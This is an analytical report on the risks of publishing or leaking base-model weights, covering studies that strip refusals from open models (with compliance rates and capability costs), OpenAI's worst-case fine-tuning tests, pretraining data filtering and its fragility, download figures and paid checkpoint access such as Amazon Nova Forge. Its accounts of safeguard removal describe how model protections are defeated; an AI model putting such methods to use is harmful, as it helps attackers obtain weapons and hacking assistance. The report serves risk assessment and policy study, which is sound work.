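Retraining can also remove refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained the 8B model on ordinary conversations in which every answer was safe, its compliance with harmful biology requests went from 0% to 86%. A company that adapts an open model for its own customers could remove its safeguards without meaning to and then publish the result.

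Removing safeguards would be less attractive if it also ruined the model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that their retrained models usually scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on harmless trivia questions, although the loss was smaller for larger models and was five points for the 405B model. Their other technique caused almost no loss.

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, looked more closely at this damage by applying two techniques for removing safeguards to six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of which reason at length before they answer. On seven tests of general ability, the harsher technique lowered performance by an average of 13.4%, and the gentler one by 2.2%. The difference was very clear for Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal rate had been 98%. The gentler technique cut that rate to 10% with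 no measurable loss of ability on average. The harsher technique cut it only to 25% and lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 80 to 31.

The harsher technique also made the models much less reliable. When Halloran asked them to summarise long conversations, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points with the harsher technique and fell slightly with the gentler one. Someone who used the harsher technique could end up with a model that answers every request but makes many factual errors.

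Neither technique worked every time. A reasoning version of Qwen3 4B still refused 71% of harmful requests after the gentler treatment, down from 81%. Halloran also shows that further training on harmless instructions makes the treated models less useful for attacks, but an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to do that.

Models rarely refused some kinds of misuse even before their safeguards were removed. Halloran gave each model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. The ordinary release of Llama 3.1 8B gave useful help with 98% of them, and the version modified with the gentler technique helped with 99%. Many hacking requests look like legitimate security work, so safety training may not teach models to refuse them. For such requests, an attacker gains almost nothing from a base model's lack of refusal training, because the public release rarely refuses them either.

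### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Removing refusals shows what a model already knows, but a serious attacker could also teach it more. OpenAI tested for this before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's training system to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

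The refusal rate dropped to nearly 0%, while performance on general tests held up. In biology, the team compared the modified model with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four tests and lower on the other three. On other tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web access.

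The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests, so removing refusals could not help. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

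According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in either field. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated marginal risk. They judged that publishing gpt-oss would add little, because on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored about as well as the released version. They had not given the other models any hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. But they used a fairly small set of training data and simple tools, and an attacker with better data might get more out of the same weights.

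The OpenAI team itself points out a weakness in this approach. If every developer compares a new model with the best public one, each release can look almost harmless while the total risk grows to a dangerous level. The team therefore recommends considering absolute risk as well. The same caution applies to leaks, since a leaked base model that adds little to today's public models still raises the baseline for judging the next one.

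It is unclear how far OpenAI's reassuring result extends to other models. Developers have since published much larger ones, including DeepSeek V4. But as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported pre-release tests of hostile fine-tuning.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

RLHF cannot protect a base model because it is applied after the base model has been trained. Even in a finished release, the protection is shallow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. Further training can remove the wrapper and make those abilities available again.

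Developers can instead filter the pretraining data, removing documents about a dangerous subject before training begins. The model then has less knowledge of that subject for an attacker to uncover. Because the filtering shapes the weights from the start, it affects every checkpoint, including the base model.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, and others on the same amount of text after removing documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers stopped training before instruction tuning, so their results apply directly to base models.

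The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The biological threat test had two versions, and on the harder one, where models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. A more elaborate filter, which used a small classifier to keep harmless documents from being removed, took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

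The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights). The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. The protections that the team had added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also weakened those protections but did not change the filtered models' scores on the threat test.

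The filtering failed when the prompt supplied the information the model needed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its developer had removed. The team notes that an attacker who can find the right document by searching could also just read it, so the model might not add much. This argument is weaker for technical material that a beginner could find but not understand.

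The researchers found that circuit breaking, a protection added after pretraining, could stop models from using harmful information in the prompt. But it failed when they both retrained the model and supplied the information. A leaked base model would lack this protection anyway, because developers add it later.

The attack's 10,000 training steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to train a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more. They suspect that good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP tests and datasets, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle getting such material would be.

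Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can produce rude text or comply with a criminal's request without having learned any particular facts, while detailed scientific knowledge has to come from a fairly small set of documents. If that is right, filtering could make a leaked base model less useful for building a weapon without improving its behaviour.

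OpenAI had less success with lighter filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving a model's exposure to a subject evidently does much less than removing nearly all of it.

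Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data with individual medical words and phrases removed. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

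Later experiments make the protection look much more fragile. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in, with models of up to about a billion parameters. They filtered out medical documents and counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, which is less text than a typical novel.

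This is a sharp contrast with the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, but the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the protection as broken when the model could predict medical prose well, and a model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with factual questions. The models and filters also differed, so the results don't show how much of the contrast comes from the measure.

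Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened the protection. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, roughly 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so the method may work better at larger sizes. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used to pretrain the largest model.

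*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the *Deep Ignorance* result. It retested the filtered and unfiltered models and concluded that their apparent difference in resistance was an artifact of how the weights happened to represent each model. Two sets of weights can produce the same outputs but respond differently to training. In a simple network, for instance, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next can leave every output unchanged, but the same training step would have a different effect.

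Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in this way took few resources and gave it the same apparent resistance, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous documents. Slow retraining is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge or that an attacker could not teach it faster. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account. Filtered models still start with less dangerous knowledge, but the objection casts serious doubt on how long that would last against a skilled attacker.

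Disputes like this are common, partly because researchers choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is a set of standard tests meant to fix this, and its makers ran it on 21 open models. Casper and colleagues report that developers of protections added after pretraining often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but even the best protections have survived only several hundred training steps when outsiders attacked them.

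### Whether base weights save an attacker work

People who consider base weights especially dangerous can accept most of this evidence. They might say that removing refusals, though easy, still takes some effort and may damage the model. An attacker who starts with a base model avoids both problems because there is no refusal training to undo.

An attacker gains little by starting from the base model if an open aligned release of the same model exists. They avoid having to remove the safeguards, but removal cost less than $200 in 2023, and the gentler technique now does it with an average loss of about 2% in ability. They also have to do the post-training themselves. That may not matter to someone who only wants insulting text or a fraudulent email, since worked examples in the prompt can get a base model to produce those. It matters much more for long technical tasks, which depend on the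 later stages of training.

In OpenAI's tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker could spend millions of dollars on extra training but could not develop a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who stole a base model would not have to do the pretraining, and could speed up the remaining work by training the model on a public assistant's answers. But anyone with access to a public assistant of similar quality would have little need for the stolen model.

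The claim that base models have no habits to undo is also doubtful. Experiments by Kissane and colleagues showed that many of them refuse harmful requests without any safety training. Halloran's study may contain another example. He describes the three models that do not reason at length as instruction-tuned, but he lists one of them as Qwen2.5-14B, Alibaba's name for the base version. If the listing is correct, a base model refused 81% of harmful requests, and he had to remove its refusals as he did with the others.

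The argument for base weights is stronger when the attacker is unskilled. Someone who uses the harsher removal technique could make the model considerably less capable, and starting from a base model would avoid that. But they could also download an uncensored model that someone more skilled has already made.

If developers invented a protection that they could add after pretraining and that attackers could not remove, an aligned release would stay safe even when attackers had its weights, but a base model from the same run would have no such protection. Leaked base weights would then be a much more serious problem than they are now, because attackers could use them to avoid a defence that worked.

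Protections added during pretraining create a similar problem for early checkpoints. Glarou and Jaggi started their suppression at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, and after 60%. The later starts made medical knowledge harder to restore but did more damage to other abilities in the larger models. A developer who chose the 60% start would have earlier checkpoints without the suppression, and would need to guard or delete them.

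A leaked base model can also do harm without anyone turning it into an assistant. Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that access to a base model makes it easier to get around the safeguards of private models that other people have built on it.

These comparisons help little when the developer has not published the weights of a model of similar ability. A base model stolen from a leading closed laboratory might then give its holder a model they could not download or make. Even so, an intruder who could choose between files would usually do better to take a helpful-only model, or to take the finished release and remove its refusals.

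## Which base models are published, and who uses them

Anyone can lawfully download a very large base model. Most are on Hugging Face, a website where developers post weights for other people to copy. The largest seems to be DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which DeepSeek posted there on 23 April 2026 alongside the finished model. At least four other developers have published base models with more than 500 billion parameters.

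| Base model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | MIT |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-Base | Xiaomi (China) | April 2026 | 1.02 trillion | MIT |
| Kimi-K2-Base | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Modified MIT |
| Mistral-Large-3-675B-Base | Mistral (France) | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
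| Nemotron 3 Ultra Base | NVIDIA (US) | June 2026 | 550 billion | Open source, by NVIDIA's description |

The sizes come from the developers' pages, including Xiaomi's announcement and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*. The Mistral details come from the European Open Source AI Index, which records separately whether a developer has published base weights. ProPakistani's *Xiaomi Just Made Powerful AI Open, Cheaper and 60% More Efficient* (2026) gives the licence for Xiaomi's release.

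Several smaller base models are still very large. DeepSeek also published V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion parameters, and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large-Base has 398 billion.

The MIT and Apache licences let people use, change and sell a model for any purpose. Moonshot's modified version adds one condition. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a company must display the name "Kimi K2" in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

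NVIDIA released the base model along with the finished model, much of the training data, its recipes and the reward model it used for RLHF. Someone who downloads all this has far more help with post-training than someone who steals only a base checkpoint.

### Flagship models that came without a base version

Many developers publish only the finished model. These large releases list no base version:

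| Release | Published | Parameters | What the developer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 120 billion and 20 billion | Two finished reasoning models |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | First half of 2026 | 1.1 trillion each | Finished models |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 1 trillion | Finished model in two number formats, and a smaller version |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Finished model |
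| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Finished model |
| Hy4 preview (Tencent) | August 2026 | 770 billion | Finished model in two number formats |

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are much larger than any base model in the first table. Outsiders can therefore study the best open models only after post-training. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* put Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top, and both are successors to models in the second table.

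When a developer doesn't publish a base model, some users ask for it or try to reconstruct it. Soon after Thinking Machines released *Inkling*, a user asked on the model's discussion page whether the company would publish the base weights. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, Morris, a researcher outside the company, retrained the smaller model to behave like a base model and published the result, as described in VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*. Other researchers can use this reconstruction, but it is not the checkpoint OpenAI had before post-training.

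The Chinese company Zhipu published a base version of GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether it published one for GLM-5, the 744-billion-parameter successor. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* dates GLM-5 to February 2026. When NVIDIA (2026) compared its own base model with other large ones that June, it used GLM-4.5-Base, which might mean that GLM-5 had no public base version. This is weak evidence, because NVIDIA also used an older DeepSeek base model when a newer one was available.

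### Why developers hold base versions back

None of these developers explains why it left out the base version, and their published views on safety don't suggest an obvious reason. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that attackers could fine-tune released weights to get around refusals, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access. This concern applies to the finished models, which OpenAI published anyway.

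Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a much fuller account of how a company decides to publish. The company compared Inkling with existing open models and had four outside organisations test it. It assumed that users would be able to remove the model's refusals, so it fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons-related knowledge and hacking. These helpful-only versions performed about as well as existing open models, and the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

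By the same reasoning, publishing Inkling's base version would probably add little risk, since it would follow instructions less well than the helpful-only versions Thinking Machines tested. But the company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

Commercial reasons seem at least as likely. A base model is a good starting point for a competitor that wants to build its own assistant. Moonshot has also become more protective of its weights in general. The K3 licence requires large companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use K3 commercially. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gave the need to make money as the reason Alibaba and Zhipu decided to keep some new models entirely closed. That explains why a company might withhold a whole model, but it is only indirect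 evidence about why one would withhold just the base version.

Download size may also be a reason in K3's case. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company began training the model for a compact format of about half a byte per parameter only at the instruction-tuning stage. A base version from before that stage would probably be a much larger download than the finished model, which already takes up 1.56 terabytes.

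### Whether base versions are becoming rarer

The newest release in the table of published base models dates from June 2026. The four large releases from July and August in the second table all came without a base model. Only two of the four developers had clearly changed their practice, so this may not be a trend.

Moonshot AI published a base version of K2 but listed none for K2.5 or K2.6. Tencent made the same change more quickly. It released a base version with Hy3 preview in April (Tencent, 2026), but *Hy4 preview* offers only instruction-following versions. Since Hy4 came out as a preview, Tencent could still add a base version.

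Inkling was Thinking Machines' first model, so the company had no earlier practice to abandon. Alibaba had become more open. *Kimi K3*, an article in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, explains that Alibaba used to offer its largest models only as a paid service. With Qwen3.8 it published one of them for the first time. It also publishes base versions of some smaller models, such as the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. When Interconnects reviewed the Qwen3.5 family, it remarked that some sizes came "even with base models", which suggests that readers could no longer take base models for granted.

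So the evidence for a trend comes mostly from Moonshot and Tencent, while DeepSeek, Xiaomi, NVIDIA and Arcee all published large base models in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's next major release would be better evidence, because it has published base versions with several of its largest models.

### How many people download them

For every model with comparable figures, the finished version gets far more downloads than the base version. Hugging Face shows a count for roughly the past month:

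| When | Model | Base version | Finished version | Finished downloads for each base download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 | 4,700 | 96,300 | 20 |
| Spring 2026 | Kimi K2 | 9,900 | 823,000 | 83 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11,400 | 2,970,000 | 261 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11,900 | 1,720,000 | 145 |
| Mid-2026 | Hy3 preview | 305 | 90,000 | 295 |

The late-2025 figures come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), the DeepSeek figures from Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* collection about three weeks after release, and the last row from Tencent's *Hy3 preview*. In each case, the base version accounted for less than 5% of the combined downloads. The K2 rows understate the difference because Moonshot published an updated instruction-following version in September 2025, which had 1.38 million downloads by spring 2026.

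The size of the gap matters much more than the exact ratios, because download counts vary widely. K2-Base went from 9,900 monthly downloads in spring 2026 to 41,977 a little later that year. The original K2-Instruct had more than 400,000 in a month, according to KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025), then fell to 96,300 and rose again to 823,000. The September version had 20,800 in late 2025 and rose to 1.38 million after Moonshot had released a better model. A 66-fold increase in the number of people who wanted the older model seems unlikely, but an automated system that repeatedly downloaded the same files could have caused the jump.

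Most of these downloads also cannot be complete copies. Even at half a byte per parameter, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up 800 gigabytes, so 2.97 million complete downloads would have transferred about 2.4 million terabytes within a few weeks. Many of the recorded downloads were probably partial, or came from software checking files that a user already had.

The counts also leave out a lot of use. DeepSeek and Tencent post their models on ModelScope, a Chinese site with its own traffic, and Tencent also uses two other sites. On Hugging Face, other users post copies under their own names. NeuraLake's *Kimi-K2-Base*, for example, is a duplicate of Moonshot's model, and its downloads don't appear in Moonshot's total. Versions converted to run on home computers also have separate counts, and nobody can count the copies that people share privately.

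A single download can also serve many people. By the day the K3 weights came out, seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and each could serve all its customers from one copy. Similarly, a company might download a base model once and turn it into a product with millions of users.

For these reasons, download counts can't show how many people misuse base models or how much harm results, but they suggest that base models appeal mainly to a small, specialised group. Someone who wants an assistant that follows instructions, for good or bad purposes, would normally choose a different kind of model.

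### The supply of uncensored models

People who want a model that doesn't refuse can choose from many ready-made ones. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 public repositories (folders of model files) of open-weight models whose safety behaviour someone had altered. The number of distinct models may well be smaller, since people often post the same model in several formats.

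Sokhansanj, a researcher at Drexel University, then tested 20 representative models with unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation, instructions for committing crimes and ways to evade regulations. The altered models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion.

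Larger models know more, so that last result doesn't mean the small models are as dangerous. But writing fake political posts may not take much knowledge, and a small uncensored model could be good enough for it.

More than half of the repositories used GGUF, a file format designed for ordinary computers. Many also stored each weight in four bits, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs but loses some accuracy. However, the most downloaded models were the larger versions at full or 16-bit precision. Some people may have downloaded these to train or convert the models themselves.

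The top 5% of suppliers received more than 60% of the downloads. If Hugging Face removed their accounts, much of the easily visible supply would disappear, although other users could repost the files.

With so many uncensored models ready to download, few people with bad intentions would need to start from a published base model.

### What people lawfully use base models for

Developers mainly recommend base models for further training. NVIDIA describes its base model as a starting point for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and custom instruction tuning, and warns that it is not meant to be an assistant. Moonshot recommends K2-Base to researchers and builders who want "full control". A hospital or law firm that wanted an assistant with its own style and rules might start from a base model to avoid having to train away another company's choices.

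Some base models also make part of this work easier. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, trained its 35-billion-parameter base model on the chat markers that instruction tuning uses. Someone can then use LoRA to teach the model to chat, which takes little compute because LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This helps anyone with a modest budget, including someone who wants an assistant that never refuses.

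Researchers also use base models to find out what pretraining alone teaches. Moonshot's own test results are a good example:

| Test | Kimi-K2-Base | Kimi-K2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 35% | 31% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 88% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48% | 75% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 26% | 54% |

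The base model did slightly better than the finished one on short factual questions, but much worse on difficult science and programming. DeepSeek's results for V4-Pro are similar. On a revised version of SimpleQA, the base model got 55% right, while the finished model got 45% without reasoning first and 58% with its longest reasoning.

As with the Trinity checkpoints, post-training seems to add few facts but much of the ability to work through a problem. These comparisons are not entirely fair, because the developers usually gave the base models several worked examples before each question. A finished model may also answer "I don't know" more often, which would lower its score on factual questions. But neither problem would explain the finished model's large lead in science and programming.

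Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, often needs both the base and finished versions. Kissane's and Du's teams could not have studied whether refusal begins in pretraining if developers had not published both versions of the same models. If Kimi K3 showed a strange behavior, an outsider could study the finished weights but would have no direct way to tell whether the behavior came from the pretraining text or from Moonshot's later training.

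Even a published base version may not settle that kind of question, since the researcher may also need to know what data the model was trained on. Mistral, for example, published the base weights of Mistral Large 3 but no information about its pretraining data. The most useful models for this work come from fully open projects such as Olmo 3, whose makers also publish data and intermediate checkpoints. Arcee's TrueBase also lets researchers examine a large model before instruction data has affected it. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* explains that later training can hide what a model has learned from its original text.

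Some writers like base models because a base model continues a draft in its existing style, while an assistant tends to reply in its own polite voice. This can be useful for fiction or parody, though base models take more trial and error.

Thinking Machines makes a broader safety argument for letting outsiders examine weights. Its staff point out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could work with open models directly. The researchers found, for instance, that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer. Developers need to know about such weaknesses, and outsiders with only a chat window would have struggled to find them.

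This is a good argument for access to weights, but less clearly one for publishing base weights, because the researchers made those discoveries by studying models that had already learned to refuse. Base versions matter most for comparing a model at different stages of training, and a developer could allow many of those comparisons without publishing anything. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers "white-box access", meaning they could examine a model's internal workings under controlled conditions.

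Controlled access would keep the weights out of criminals' hands, and the developer could withdraw access if something went wrong. But the developer would also decide who studies its model and on what terms, and could end access before anyone could repeat an embarrassing result. With published weights, a critic doesn't need the developer's permission and can still run the same experiment years later.

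## What is bought and sold

Some companies pay for access to checkpoints from before RLHF, even though anyone can download other base models for free. They train the checkpoints on the seller's machines, and the seller keeps the weights. Criminals mostly buy access to chatbots that will answer their questions, and the sellers usually build these chatbots on commercial services or free models. There seems to be no publicly documented sale of a stolen base model.

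### Amazon Nova Forge

The clearest example of the lawful trade is Nova Forge, a service that lets customers build their own versions of Nova, Amazon's family of language models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, launched it on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers start from a pre-trained, mid-trained or post-trained checkpoint, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*. The first two predate post-training, so Amazon sells access to checkpoints from before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

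Customers want these weights partly because a finished model tends to lose skills it had before when it is trained heavily on new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A drug company could face this problem if it trained a finished model on decades of laboratory reports that no public model has been trained on. *AWS Nova Forge could be your company's cue* (Moore, 2025) reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, compared the problem to learning a language, which is easier for a child than for an adult. Nova Forge customers can add their data at an earlier stage and mix it with training data selected by Amazon, so that training continues to cover general skills while the model learns the new material.

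On its product page, AWS recommends the pre-trained checkpoint for customers with large amounts of raw text and the mid-trained one for those with less. Customers can then do instruction tuning, starting from the checkpoint they have just made, Nova's base checkpoint, or Amazon's instruction-tuned model. They can also add reinforcement learning in which their own software, such as a physics simulator, scores the model's work. Someone who stole a Nova base checkpoint would not get Amazon's data, training recipes or machines.

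Nova Forge cost $100,000 a year at launch, CNBC reported. Amazon left the price out of its announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025). The fee does not cover computing or help from Amazon's engineers, and computing can easily cost more than the subscription. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* lists 16 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for further pretraining of the first Nova Lite model. If a chip rented for $4 an hour, all 128 would cost about $12,000 a day, and the bill would pass $100,000 in just over eight days.

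CNBC named Reddit, Booking.com, Sony, Nimbus Therapeutics and the Nomura Research Institute as customers. Reddit used the service to build a model for moderating posts, and its chief technology officer says on the product page that the model is replacing several older ones.

This customer list is weaker evidence of demand for early checkpoints than it seems, because several customers quoted on the product page describe post-training methods. Nimbus used supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning on Nova 2 Lite to predict the properties of molecules, and Sony used reinforcement fine-tuning to speed up its review of documents and other assessments. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, mentions "two-stage model customization" without naming the checkpoint it started from. Some customers may use the pre-trained checkpoint, but Amazon has not published how many do.

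At launch, customers could customise only Nova 2 Lite, a small, fast model, according to VentureBeat. CNBC cited a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which all the Nova models together had less than 5% of the business market. Customers were therefore paying for a convenient way to add their data to a mid-range model, and what they paid is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for a base model from a leading laboratory.

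Amazon still offered early Nova checkpoints in December 2026, but alongside free alternatives. When Nova Forge launched, VentureBeat reported that it worked only with Nova models and that AWS had no plans to add others. The product page now also lists open-weight models such as Qwen, Gemma, Nemotron and Ergo, an assistant for software and office work. Amazon (2026) released Ergo's weights on 1 December and said it did so because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Some of them presumably wanted control that Nova Forge does not give.

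### How much control Amazon keeps

AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* describes how customers get access. They check that they have administrator rights on their AWS account, request access, wait for an email from the Nova team, and then add a label to the account role that will run the training. AWS's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*, describes much the same process. Neither guide explains how the Nova team decides whom to approve. The team may study what each customer plans to build, or only check who they are and whether they can pay.

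Customers with an approved business reason can ask Amazon to loosen a model's refusals. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* divides the adjustable safeguards into four areas: safety (weapons, drugs and dangerous activities), sensitive content (nudity, profanity and bullying), fairness, and security (malware and other malicious content). A customer can loosen security alone, the other three together, or all four. Protections for children and privacy stay on in every case.

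These settings change the model itself as well as the filter that checks its answers. Amazon supplies a small set of added weights that makes the model less likely to refuse in the approved areas. Amazon's *Teaching models to forget* gives the results for Nova 2 Lite:

| Type of request | Ordinary model refused | Loosened model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 87% | 33% |
| Security | 92% | 46% |
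| Sensitive content | 79% | 34% |
| Fairness | 52% | 24% |
| Red-team prompts (written to test the safeguards) | 98% | 47% |

The loosened model lost less than two percentage points on each of three tests of general ability. A film company that needs summaries of violent scripts, or a security team that writes fake phishing emails to train staff, can therefore get a less restricted model lawfully and does not need a base checkpoint. The loosened model still refused considerably more requests than some open models whose safeguards outsiders have removed, such as Halloran's version of Llama 3.1 8B.

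A customer who starts from the pre-trained checkpoint gets a model without Amazon's post-training. AWS expects its data mix to preserve some safety behaviour, and it offers tools for training a model to follow its guidelines, but its launch post describes those tools as something customers "can" use. A customer who skipped them and trained the model to answer everything might end up with a helpful-only model on Amazon's servers.

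Amazon would still have some ways to notice. When a customer runs a Forge model on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform, automated classifiers check the requests and answers for harmful material, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. If the classifiers find a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer to explain it and may suspend a customer who refuses to answer or comply. AWS also blocks apparent images of child sexual abuse and may report them.

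No person reads the requests or answers, and SageMaker doesn't store them. This protects companies with confidential data, but an investigator could not later read what a suspicious customer had asked. A patient attacker who made each request look harmless might never set off the classifiers.

Amazon restricts access to the weights much more than it restricts their use. On HyperPod, the AWS system for large training runs, Amazon keeps the checkpoints in storage that it manages and encrypts with its own keys. Customers can test the model there or run it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. For security reasons, they also cannot log in to the main training machine in SageMaker jobs, according to AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models*.

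For one newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from multi-step tasks, AWS delivers the trained model as a "restricted model package". AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* states that customers cannot download, export or view the model data inside. They get an identifier for running tests on the model, and the file stays in Amazon's storage.

AWS's service terms also forbid customers to extract model weights from its AI services, which explicitly include Nova Forge (AWS, 2026). Customers may not train another AI model on the services' output either, unless the service allows it, which rules out most distillation.

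AWS's service terms give a customer exclusive use of a model customised in Bedrock, but a customer who stopped paying AWS could not move a Nova model to another provider. AWS's product page says "Every model you build stays yours", which could give the false impression that customers own a file they can take away.

### Tinker and other access to base models

Thinking Machines sells a similar service called Tinker, but most of the weights behind it were already public. Customers write their own training code and send instructions to Tinker, which runs the training on the company's machines. Anyone can sign up, since the company has ended its waiting list.

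In April 2026, Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* listed 22 models, seven of them base models. The largest base model was DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with 671 billion parameters. The company advised customers to choose a base model only for research or if they planned to do all the post-training themselves. For most other purposes, it recommended a finished model.

Tinker's customers can use the models they train outside the service. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains how to save the LoRA weights that training adds. A customer can then combine them with the public base model from Hugging Face on another machine. This hardly increases the risk from the base model, because it was free to download before Tinker offered it. Customers pay for the use of expensive chips and the work of keeping them running.

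Thinking Machines sells access to its own model, Inkling, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company put the full weights on Hugging Face at the same time. Anyone who downloads them has to accept Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). The company can enforce the policy on Tinker but not on a private computer.

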